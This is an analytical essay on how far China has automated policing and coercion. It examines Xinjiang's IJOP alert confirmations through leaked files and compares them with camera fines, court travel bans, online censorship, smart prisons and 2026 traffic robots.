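The Irish Times' *China Cables* observed that the authorities judged that almost everyone flagged in Bulletin No. 14 should be detained or interned. This describes the officials' judgement fairly, apart from the uncertainty over the 5,508, but they could have reached it in at least three ways even if the software was inaccurate.

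*"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017), which the same command issued four days after Bulletin No. 14, let local authorities clear a flagged person only if they could "eliminate suspicion". Otherwise, they had to send the person for "concentrated training" and investigate further there. The bulletin was about Zapya, an app for sharing files between nearby phones. IJOP had found almost 1.87 million Uyghur users and narrowed them down to 40,557 with "harmful tags", many of them linked to unauthorised imams or to people who had gone abroad. Local authorities had three days to check them one by one and report back.

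An officer could easily confirm that a man had the app and that his uncle was an unauthorised imam, but the man might still be harmless. To let him go, the officer had to rule out a hidden danger within three days, which is almost impossible. Bulletin No. 14 also instructed local authorities to choose the measure by the number and weight of a person's tags, with harsher measures for people with several tags. The listed measures ranged from surveillance to criminal detention and did not include release.

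Quotas could produce the same result. If a county must intern 870 people and receives a list of 1,000 names, it can meet the quota by confirming 87 percent of them, however accurate the list is. According to ICIJ, later reports described police orders to round up nearly 40 percent of adults in some southern villages. A target that large would leave officers little reason to study individual alerts.

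Officers may also defer to the system because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there are grounds to doubt it. Telling officers that computers cannot lie would encourage this bias. But an officer who believes the computer and one who only fears his superior would record the same decision. Telling them apart would require knowing whether officers were equally willing to lock up people whom no computer had flagged.

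Officials often gave reasons other than an IJOP alert for interning people. Teams of officials living in the villages met every evening to discuss what they had learned on their visits. Zenz quotes a June 2017 report from a forestry department's team, which had sent 54 "untrustworthy" people to a legal study school, a name for a form of internment, as a result of such meetings. In the Karakax file, an IJOP alert was only the sixth most common of eight kinds of reason for internment. Another was the label "untrustworthy", which applied to 116 of the 484 people in re-education with a recorded reason. For 88 of them it was effectively the only reason, and officials usually applied it to people simply because they were born after 1980. Some of the labels may also have come from IJOP. But since officials were willing to intern people because of when they were born, automation bias is not needed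 to explain why they confirmed nearly every alert.

### An official who stopped finding suspects

Another leaked file, the Aksu List, is titled "List of IJOP Trainees" and contains more than 2,000 names from part of Aksu prefecture. An anonymous source sent it to Radio Free Asia in late 2018. Human Rights Watch (2020) concluded that IJOP had apparently flagged the people on it, and that officials then evaluated them and sent them to camps. Relatives abroad recognised 18 of the names. The recorded offence of one detainee, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, was receiving four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch rang that number and reached her sister.

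The list cannot give a confirmation rate because it omits anyone an official cleared, but it does show what officials let through. They gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10 percent of the detentions, but did not accuse any of those people of violence or of planning it. They detained about four in five of this group because of something a relative had done. They detained another person who had lost an identity card that somebody else then used, a mistake that any serious check should have caught.

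Officials sent one man to a camp because "suspicion [of him] cannot be eliminated", which is nearly the wording of the rule in Bulletin No. 20. The list left Xinjiang about a year before ICIJ published the bulletins, so the entry is good evidence that the rule was real and that officials followed it.

In mid-2019, an official who worked on IJOP alerts told Human Rights Watch that officials used discretion in both directions. At first the authorities arrested people for spreading terrorist videos or funding a banned group. Once they had quotas to meet, officials went well beyond the software's alerts, seizing people who argued with neighbours, drank or were lazy, and accusing them of extremism.

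Later the official and colleagues "rarely marked someone as suspicious". If the system had lost track of a villager, they went to his home and asked whether he had been working in the fields. When he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. The official said they handled all the other checks the same way, but was unsure whether the reason was conscience or tiredness.

This is the clearest account of enforcers routinely overruling IJOP. A rate can't be calculated from one person's memory, but the confirmation rate in that area must have fallen far below the June 2017 level. The account also counts against automation bias as the main explanation, since tired people who trusted the computer would presumably have accepted its flags. These officials took the easiest way to close a case, which on some of the app's forms was to give an innocent explanation. Some of them may also have known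 that the flags were foolish.

It also doesn't fit the idea of a deliberate check very well. A superior who wanted alerts properly reviewed would have been dismayed to learn that officers were suggesting the answers, because they would have cleared a real attacker as readily as a farmer.

### Written judgements in Karakax

The Karakax List, which Zenz studied, covers a later decision. It contains assessments of 311 detainees from Karakax county who had relatives abroad, and most of it seems to date from the first half of 2019. Local officials recommended releasing 74 percent of the detainees, or leaving them free if they were already out. Another 13 percent only had to finish the minimum one year in the camp. The remaining 12.5 percent had to stay longer or faced something worse.

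Officials were usually deciding whether a person had changed enough to leave, not whether the authorities had been right to detain him, so this very high rate overstates how often they corrected the system. They mentioned the family's behaviour in about 60 percent of cases, including whether relatives cooperated with neighbourhood officials and attended flag-raising ceremonies. In one exception, officials recommended releasing an "untrustworthy" person born in the 1990s because the detainee had no extreme religious thinking. The file gives no reason for the internment beyond that description, so the officials came close to admitting that there had never been a reason for it.

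The officials did exercise judgement, sometimes erratically. The file shows that they reversed earlier recommendations for release eleven times. In one case they first recommended release because the detainee's relatives were behaving well, then changed their minds because the family's relationships were "complicated". They later recommended release again on the original ground, and finally decided on more "study". Detainees interned for religious reasons were twice as likely as the average to have to stay.

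Policy probably explains much of the high release rate. Nearly all the detainees would have completed a year of detention by June 2019, and satellite images show that three of the county's camps lost their fences and watchtowers in the first half of that year. Release often meant close supervision or a job in an industrial park. Officials allowed one person to work in a park but not to "graduate" from the camp.

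The camp manual in the China Cables required officials to check IJOP for new problems with detainees or their families before releasing anyone. A detainee who satisfied the camp staff could therefore still be held because of an alert about a relative.

### Cleared and still watched in Urumqi

Police reports from the regional capital show that officers investigated some people and judged them harmless. The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021) describes an IJOP order to investigate a WeChat group in which someone had offered free travel to Yunnan. The group had more than 200 members from ethnic minorities, many of them relatives of prisoners. In 2018 police in Xiheba precinct questioned a Uyghur man who had no criminal record and had never heard of the group. They wrote that he "has good behavior and we do not have any suspicion".

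The officers rejected the suspicion in the alert but still confiscated the man's phone for inspection and had the neighbourhood "control and monitor" him, which meant regular visits from an official. His eldest sister's religious activities seem to have been the real reason. Some of the 2,096 people under surveillance in Bulletin No. 14 may also have been monitored after officers rejected the original suspicion. His case could count as either a rejected or a confirmed alert, depending on the definition, so a single rate can hide outcomes like his.

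Police sometimes cleared a person completely. In Shuimogou district, they investigated a young woman because a school friend had gone to study at Stanford University and the two sometimes talked on WeChat. They found nothing wrong, noted that she took part in flag-raising ceremonies, and wrote that she was "cleared from suspicion". The Intercept does not specify whether IJOP had started the inquiry, so the case does not show that officers could overrule the platform.

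In one week in April 2018, police in Qidaowan precinct searched 2,057 people's phones, ran 935 facial recognition checks and recorded "No suspects". This was mass screening, and most of the people had probably not set off an alert, so the result does not show that officers dismissed every alert. The authorities had already removed many of the people they distrusted from the city, which left fewer suspects for the checks to find.

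A screenshot from a police app shows how little an officer might have to decide. The software had found a 95.58 percent match between a face and a person on a watch list. The officer was to arrest the person immediately if the match was correct and otherwise to collect information. As with arrest orders in the 2017 app, the officer could apparently reject the match but not the order.

The same database records more than two million checkpoint stops over two years, including whether police let the person go. Anyone with access could count how often police let people go after a red or orange warning. The Intercept's article does not include that count, which would be a far better measure of officers' discretion than a few striking cases.

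### Whether the platform replaced human judgement

Human Rights Watch found that officials evaluated the people whom IJOP flagged, and that police and other administrative officials decided whether to detain them, with no apparent role for prosecutors or courts. The Urumqi officers investigated the man in their case and reached a sensible conclusion about him. Mulvenon told ICIJ that IJOP "infantilizes" the people who carry out its orders and substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgement, but the second claim is wrong if taken literally.

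His claim is more accurate for June 2017, when human review changed so few outcomes. The instruction to set measures by the weight of a person's tags gave the software influence over punishment as well as suspicion. But much of what overrode the officers' judgement came from other people. Officials set the quotas and decided that any remaining doubt justified sending someone to a camp, and Zhu told them to intensify the checks. A junior officer with a paper list and the same orders would have had almost as little freedom.

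The low number of clearances is strong evidence against the view that human reviewers are kept as a check to protect citizens, who should have gone free when officers found no evidence of wrongdoing. It is weaker evidence against the view that reviewers are kept as a check to protect the ruler. If the leadership wanted people interned for having religious relatives, reviewers who confirmed those alerts were doing what it wanted.

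### Alerts elsewhere in China

Xinjiang's 87 percent is not a reasonable guess for another province, even though Human Rights Watch argued in 2019 that the basic design of Xinjiang's systems resembled what police were planning across the country. The rate came as much from quotas, severe penalties and a presumption of guilt as from the software, and a city that sends warnings about fraud has little use for such measures.

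CETC, which built IJOP, also built a system of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region. Many people in Ningxia are Hui, another mainly Muslim minority. Human Rights Watch found a January 2020 procurement document listing a price of about 281 million yuan. It is unclear how the police have used the system, and a purchase record cannot show how many alerts officers reject.

More recent reports describe alerts that give officers little to confirm. Police systems tag some foreign correspondents and automatically alert local officers when one of these journalists enters an area, according to a Chinascope summary of a Deutsche Welle report from May 2026. The police can then pressure a journalist's sources before an interview. An officer who receives such an alert decides whether to act on it but does not need to judge whether the journalist is dangerous.

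The official accounts of the grid platforms in Xinyang and Puyang give the number of cases handled and the time taken, but not how often workers find that a report was mistaken. Hong Kong's police could more easily produce such a figure because their facial recognition system logs every search. They could publish how many matches reviewers rejected and what officers then did about the people concerned.

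## Where China has automated coercion and where it has kept people

A driver in China who crosses a solid line in front of a traffic camera can receive a fine, accept it and pay it on a phone without speaking to anyone. When IJOP flagged someone in 2017, an official usually went to their home. The same national ministry oversees both police forces, so a good explanation of why China keeps human enforcers should also account for where it has replaced them.

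The four jobs let readers compare measures that otherwise have little in common. The last two rows describe Xinjiang from 2017 to 2019.

| Measure | Who collects data | Who verifies | Who decides | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera fine of up to 200 yuan | Camera | Person | Software | Driver pays through an app |
| Travel ban on a court debtor | Court staff | Court staff | Court president | Ticketing software |
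| Deletion of an online post | Software | Software, with people for hard cases | Software, with people for hard cases | Software |
| Arrest at a checkpoint | Machines | Officer | Headquarters or software | Officer |
| Detention in a camp | Machines and officials | Officials | Officials, often under quotas | Officers |

### Fines without an officer

In *交警非现场执法的规范构建* (2021), Yu Lingyun, a Tsinghua University law professor who has advised on the rules, explains how camera fines work. The camera photographs the car, and a person checks the image before it enters the penalty system. The driver then receives a notice, usually by text message, and can look up the evidence on an app or a self-service machine. If the driver accepts it, the software matches the offence to a fixed penalty and issues a decision with a serial number and an electronic stamp.

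This route covers warnings and fines of up to 200 yuan. An officer handles larger fines, the suspension or loss of a licence, and cases in which the driver disputes the record. A computer could work out a 500 yuan fine as easily as a 200 yuan one, so technical limits alone do not explain the 200 yuan threshold. Yu's reason for it is that the software cannot weigh circumstances, which does little obvious harm when the penalty is small and fixed. Roadside officers hardly weigh circumstances either, since they enter a code for the offence and pick the matching amount.

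The manual check is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Cameras produce so many images that police forces have used auxiliaries and hired members of the public to screen them. Courts treat the screening as a preliminary step, so a driver cannot sue over it. Yu expects better equipment to make the check unnecessary one day, which fits the technical explanation that people remain because the equipment is not yet good enough.

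The software's decisions also lack an officer's signature, although the penalty law at the time required one and made no exception for machines. One review body cancelled a fine for this reason, and one court found the omission unlawful. Other courts called it a minor flaw or accepted the electronic stamp in place of a signature. The police dropped the signature from one of the most common penalties in the country, which suggests that they don't keep people in the process mainly to have a name on the file.

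### The errors and Article 41

Drivers and lawyers had complained about the cameras for years. Equipment lost data during uploads. Drivers whose number plates had been copied had to prove that the car in the picture was not theirs. Most cameras cannot identify the driver, so Article 114 of the traffic law lets police penalise the vehicle's owner or manager instead (China Daily, *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Road Traffic Safety*, 2015). Some owners paid strangers to take the penalty points for them. A court in Hainan found that slow notice was one reason the same car had repeatedly been caught speeding.

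Article 41 of the Administrative Penalty Law, which the legislature revised in January 2021, addresses some of these complaints. Agencies must check that their cameras are lawful and meet technical standards, mark them clearly and publish their locations, according to the English text in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021). They must also review each recording, and they cannot use it as evidence if it fails the review or was never reviewed. They must promptly notify the people they accuse and give them a convenient way to respond. The law does not require a human to do the review, though the traffic police's own rules do.

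That April, before the revised law took effect, a camera at an expressway fork in Foshan, Guangdong, became notorious. It had recorded 184,373 violations in just over a year, or nearly 490 a day. A commercial app had put the number at 624,149, which the police denied in a statement carried by 环球网's *佛山交警回应“高速路口62万人被罚”*. They pointed out that accidents there had fallen from 85 to 39 a year, but they also had the road's owner add a dashed line where drivers could change lanes and put up signs further ahead of the fork.

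The manual check could not have solved this problem, because most of the cars presumably had crossed the line and a careful reviewer would have confirmed nearly every photograph. Xinjiang's officers likewise had no way to object to the rule that triggered an electricity alert.

In December 2021 the police ministry warned forces not to let cameras become "tools for imposing fines", China Daily's *Red light for misuse of traffic cameras* reported. The article put traffic fines in 2020, including those issued by officers, at about 300 billion yuan. That would be about 800 yuan per motor vehicle in China.

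Contesting a fine can still be difficult. In a 2024 appeal to the Guangzhou city government, a driver named Chen said he had challenged a fine through the official app because the photograph was unclear. The app rejected the challenge the same day. He said he could not reach a person on the hotline, so he accepted and paid the fine, which was the only way to get the document he needed to appeal. Yu had described other drivers in the same position three years earlier. In another 2024 appeal in Guangzhou, a driver said the camera record placed him at the mouth of a tunnel he had not used, but the police maintained that he had broken the rule there.

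### Refused tickets and deleted posts

Courts can bar people who fail to pay a judgment debt from flying, taking high-speed trains and buying other things that count as luxuries. Under the Supreme People's Court's rules, the president of the court signs the order. Ticketing systems then block the sale every time the debtor tries to buy, without a clerk's approval. By the end of 2018 the systems had blocked the sale of about 17.5 million air tickets and 5.5 million high-speed rail tickets, according to the National Public Credit Information Centre, though its count includes people on other blacklists. Debtors who think a court has blacklisted them by mistake can ask it for a correction and, if it refuses, go to the next court up.

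One signature can therefore lead to hundreds of refusals. Zhengzhou's health codes worked in much the same way, except that the people who gave the order had no authority to do so.

Online censorship is more automated. Ryan and colleagues found that software now does much of the work, scanning posts and deleting banned material within seconds. People still handle satire, coded language, shifts in what is politically sensitive, and minority languages. The evidence includes more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers. Baidu, the Chinese search company, sells a system in which software checks posts first and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers, whose decisions help train the software. Tencent, which owns the WeChat app, gives users risk scores and increases penalties for repeated violations.

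Of all these measures, censorship fits the technical explanation best. Reviewers correct the software's mistakes, which improves it, so the researchers expect platforms to need fewer reviewers over time. Job advertisements do not show how many posts the software wrongly deletes, and the companies describing their systems also want to sell them. Blame explains little here, because the law holds the platform responsible for a post whether an employee or a program let it through.

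Checkpoint gates in Xinjiang were partly automated. They raised the alarm by themselves, but officers had to take the person away. Their main advantage over sending an officer to visit was that the suspect came to the checkpoint.

### City brains and smart prisons

A "city brain" is a platform that combines a city's cameras, sensors and records. In a tender for such a system, officials in Zhangjiang, part of Shanghai's Pudong district, promised to "intelligently enforce the law" against illegal parking, street vendors and badly parked shared bicycles. Baidu won the contract. Ryan and colleagues could not establish what this meant in practice, but suggest the system might find the owner of a parked car and send an electronic fine. The tender is evidence that officials wanted to extend camera fines to other street offences, but it does not show that they have done so.

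In 2020 the police ministry's newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system had matched a man on the street to a known fugitive and alerted the police, who arrested him within 17 minutes. The system automated the identification, but the arrest still required officers. Hangzhou added the language model DeepSeek-R1 to its city brain in February 2025, and many police bureaus announced similar steps that year. Most wanted help with assessing risk, analysing data and dispatching officers. Ryan and colleagues judged in December 2025 that such uses were still at an early stage.

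Prisons lack several technical obstacles that police face outside. The authorities know where every inmate is, control the cameras and do not need anyone's consent. State media counted more than 100 "smart prisons" in August 2023. Yancheng Prison, which holds high-profile inmates, was installing a system to track them around the clock and write a daily report on each one. At Panyu Prison in Guangzhou, a facial recognition roll call flags prisoners who seem angry, and a psychologist then intervenes. Prison officials in Fujian said in March 2025 that they were using DeepSeek to build profiles of prisoners and predict their behavior.

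None of these accounts describes a machine that punishes a prisoner by itself. One supplier offers scores for how dangerous and how "vicious" an inmate is, but these are for officers to refer to. This is slight evidence against the technical view, since a program could easily use such a score to withdraw a privilege. But prisons also need staff to open doors and stop fights, and if they are already on the wing, responding to alerts adds little work.

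### The robots of 2026

Traffic robots are the police machines that people in China are most likely to meet. Hangzhou started with one in late 2025 and has had 15 on duty since the May holiday in 2026. They direct traffic, answer tourists' questions and tell riders to get back behind the line. *劝导交通违法23万余次 这位“交警”又有新技能* (骆 and 李, 2026) reports that they had given more than 230,000 warnings by mid-September. That is roughly one every five minutes for each robot on duty.

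China's traffic police robots automatically select whom to warn, but they do not punish anyone. Popa (2026) notes in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* that human officers keep the enforcement powers. *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes a deputy squadron head directing traffic on one side of a crossing while a robot works on the other.

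Similar robots were on duty in more than 20 cities by August, according to 赵 and 何 (2026), in *交警机器人在20多个城市上岗，现场看它如何指挥交通*. These deployments are often trials. Shanghai tested two robots in July around its AI conference. The city government's *新型交管机器人亮相申城，试点赋能道路交通管理* (2026) says that they gave spoken warnings and that one of the next aims was for them to help officers with on-the-spot enforcement. Changsha began a trial on public roads on 18 November, according to 华声在线's *智能“新警员”上岗* (2026).

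China has automated how patrol machines move more than how they act. At a police technology exhibition in Lianyungang in September, Jiangsu province showed patrol cars that drive themselves through shopping districts while officers remotely control the police equipment on board (胡兰兰, 2026, *第三届公共安全科技装备展连云港开幕*). *未来已来* (任国勇 and 陈彦, 2026) describes units already patrolling the city, each with five officers and auxiliaries, including a commander, as well as a humanoid robot, a robot dog, a drone and an unmanned car. The machines send pictures back to headquarters if something happens. In Suzhou, a commander in an armed response vehicle can send orders to several units with one tap.

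Police in Wuxi, also in Jiangsu, plan to let their robots patrol housing estates alone. *AI-empowered safety* (蔺, 2026) explains that the robots would report incidents to the command centre, and officers wearing augmented reality glasses would see what the robots see and direct them remotely. The police would need fewer people on the street, but a person would still give the robots their orders.

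One product at Lianyungang, the AI Patrol Net-launch Robot Dog Pro made by the Chinese company Nexwise, is supposed to work differently. It fires a net at a person who raises a knife. Tay (2026), in *How to catch a baddie*, reports that its makers have trained it to respond on its own to more than 200 situations, including suspicious or hostile behaviour. If the net works without an operator's approval, the dog does three of the four jobs in a second or two, verifying the threat, deciding to use force and using it.

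Nexwise has sold its robot dog to 30 cities in nine provinces, and it has patrolled in Ningxia, Guangxi and Zhuhai and at the National Games in 2025. Tay saw a demonstration but does not describe the dog netting a member of the public. Buyers may use it mainly for patrols and keep the net under an officer's control. That safety setting would matter more than the advertised features, and a city could change it without buying a new dog.

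A research institute of the police ministry hosted the exhibition, according to Zhao (2026) in *GT on the spot*. A ministry with a firm rule against automated force would probably have kept this machine out, though exhibiting a machine does not amount to approving how it works. Other machines there, such as a robot that retrieves explosives, had a human operator.

### Have the machines replaced anyone?

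In Hangzhou, traffic robots reduced police workload at important junctions by 30 to 50 percent during rush hours, according to 骆 and 李. An officer told them that her colleagues could now drink some water and give more attention to emergencies and to people who needed help. She did not mention job cuts. Zhejiang Daily's *“杭警智行”交管机器人升级版上岗* (2026) reports that the city's traffic police want robots to free officers and auxiliaries from repetitive and exhausting work.

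No Chinese city appears to have announced that it cut police or grid jobs because of AI. Such cuts would be awkward to announce, and a force could make them by leaving posts empty when people retire. Many forces also want more officers than they have. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes suppliers at a Beijing exhibition in June who promised to reduce the need for staff while frontline officers are scarce. A force with vacancies can use the staff time it saves to cover them before it dismisses anyone.

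National headcounts are too poor to show whether software has replaced people. No reliable national count of grid workers has followed the pandemic figure. The reported 1.2 million auxiliary police at the end of 2024 is well below the estimates from around 2015, but the figures come from different sources and may not cover the same people. Nobody has attributed the difference to software. Chinascope has also relayed a plan to turn auxiliaries into civil servants, which would make them harder to dismiss.

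Technology appears to account for a small share of China's police spending. National spending on public security was about 1.39 trillion yuan in both 2019 and 2020, according to official accounts. Tay cites a China Daily figure of 25.5 billion yuan for police information technology in 2025, up from 10.8 billion in 2015. The 2025 figure equals less than 2 percent of the 2019 total. It may leave out camera networks that other departments bought, but technology probably hasn't replaced wages in these budgets.

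### Four explanations and their predictions

Each of the four views leads to predictions about which measures the authorities automate first, how staffing changes as AI improves, and who is allowed to override the software.

| View | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical limits** | *First:* tasks that need no physical work and little local knowledge | Fits fines, tickets and censorship, but not the 200 yuan limit |
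| | *Staffing:* falls, beginning with data collection and sorting | Software has taken over some sorting, but no city has reported cuts |
| | *Override:* whoever knows something the software doesn't | Fits censorship and disputed fines, but not Xinjiang's arrest orders |
| **Blame** | *First:* measures unlikely to cause a scandal | Doubtful, because camera fines caused several |
| | *Staffing:* people who sign stay and others go | No sign of this |
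| | *Override:* officers may on paper but seldom dare | Fits Xinjiang in 2017, though some officials there later cleared most alerts |
| **Loyalty test** | *First:* work that reveals little about an official | Fits traffic duty, but the other views predict this too |
| | *Staffing:* stays high in political work even when software could do it | Possible, but no separate counts exist |
| | *Override:* officers may, and superiors judge them by it | Xinjiang punished leniency, but nobody has shown that it planned a test |
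| **Deliberate check** | *First:* measures that do little harm when wrong | Fits small fines, but not health codes |
| | *Staffing:* trained reviewers stay even when software makes fewer mistakes | Hong Kong promises trained reviewers, while the mainland has used hired helpers to check fines |
| | *Override:* reviewers who can safely refuse | Partly fits fines, but not Xinjiang |

The technical view best answers the first question, though not every case favors it over the others. All four views predict that software will refuse train tickets before it runs interrogations, so that observation does little to distinguish them. The 200 yuan limit is more informative because software could easily go above it, but the people who wrote the rules stopped there anyway. Although it concerns only parking and lane changes, the limit is some of the best evidence in China of a deliberate check that protects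 citizens.

China still has about two million police, even though its traffic cameras are more than twenty years old and have taken over an enormous amount of work. The cameras mostly caught offences that no officer would have seen, so they added penalties without removing many officers. The technical view attributes the lack of job cuts to the machines being new. That may be true of Hangzhou's robots, which have been at work for seven months, but it doesn't explain why the cameras replaced so few officers.

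The measures differ most in how people can get a decision overridden. A driver can take a disputed fine to an officer, then to a review body and a court, even if the app makes this harder than it should be. A court debtor can ask for a correction. Someone on a police watch list has no comparable published route. Penalties have become more automated where the law gives people more ways to object, possibly because an agency that automates millions of small penalties will make mistakes in public and need a routine way to fix them.

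### Penalties that are cheap to undo

A simpler account is that officials automate penalties they can easily reverse, though this explains Xinjiang poorly. Officials can refund a fine, lift a travel ban or restore a deleted post, but they cannot give back a year in a camp. This would explain why an officer must handle the loss of a driving licence. It would hold even if the leadership did not care about rights, since a refund is also less trouble than a scandal. But officials in Xinjiang interned people because they were born after 1980, so concern about irreversible mistakes was not why they kept humans in the process.

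The state's control over something the person needs may matter more. Drivers have to settle their fines before the car's annual inspection, debtors need tickets to travel, and writers need a platform. In each case the person has to come to the software. To detain someone, the police have to find them and may have to use force. This explanation resembles the technical view but leads to a different forecast, because better language models would not help much with an arrest, while a robot that can hold someone down would. It also suggests that automated coercion is more likely to spread to bank accounts, passports and online identities than to police cells.

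Local governments short of funds also have a financial reason to automate fines, whatever they think about blame, loyalty or human oversight. A camera fine brings in revenue and costs very little once the camera is installed, whereas detaining someone means paying for guards and food.

Grid work survives partly because grid workers deliver services that residents want and the posts give some local people a job. If employment were the main purpose, the number of workers should rise when jobs are scarce and change little when software improves. Employment may be the main purpose of the full-time posts in Shenzhen, which were badly paid but offered steady work. It explains much less about the couriers and delivery riders whom Sanmenxia has signed up, because they already have jobs.
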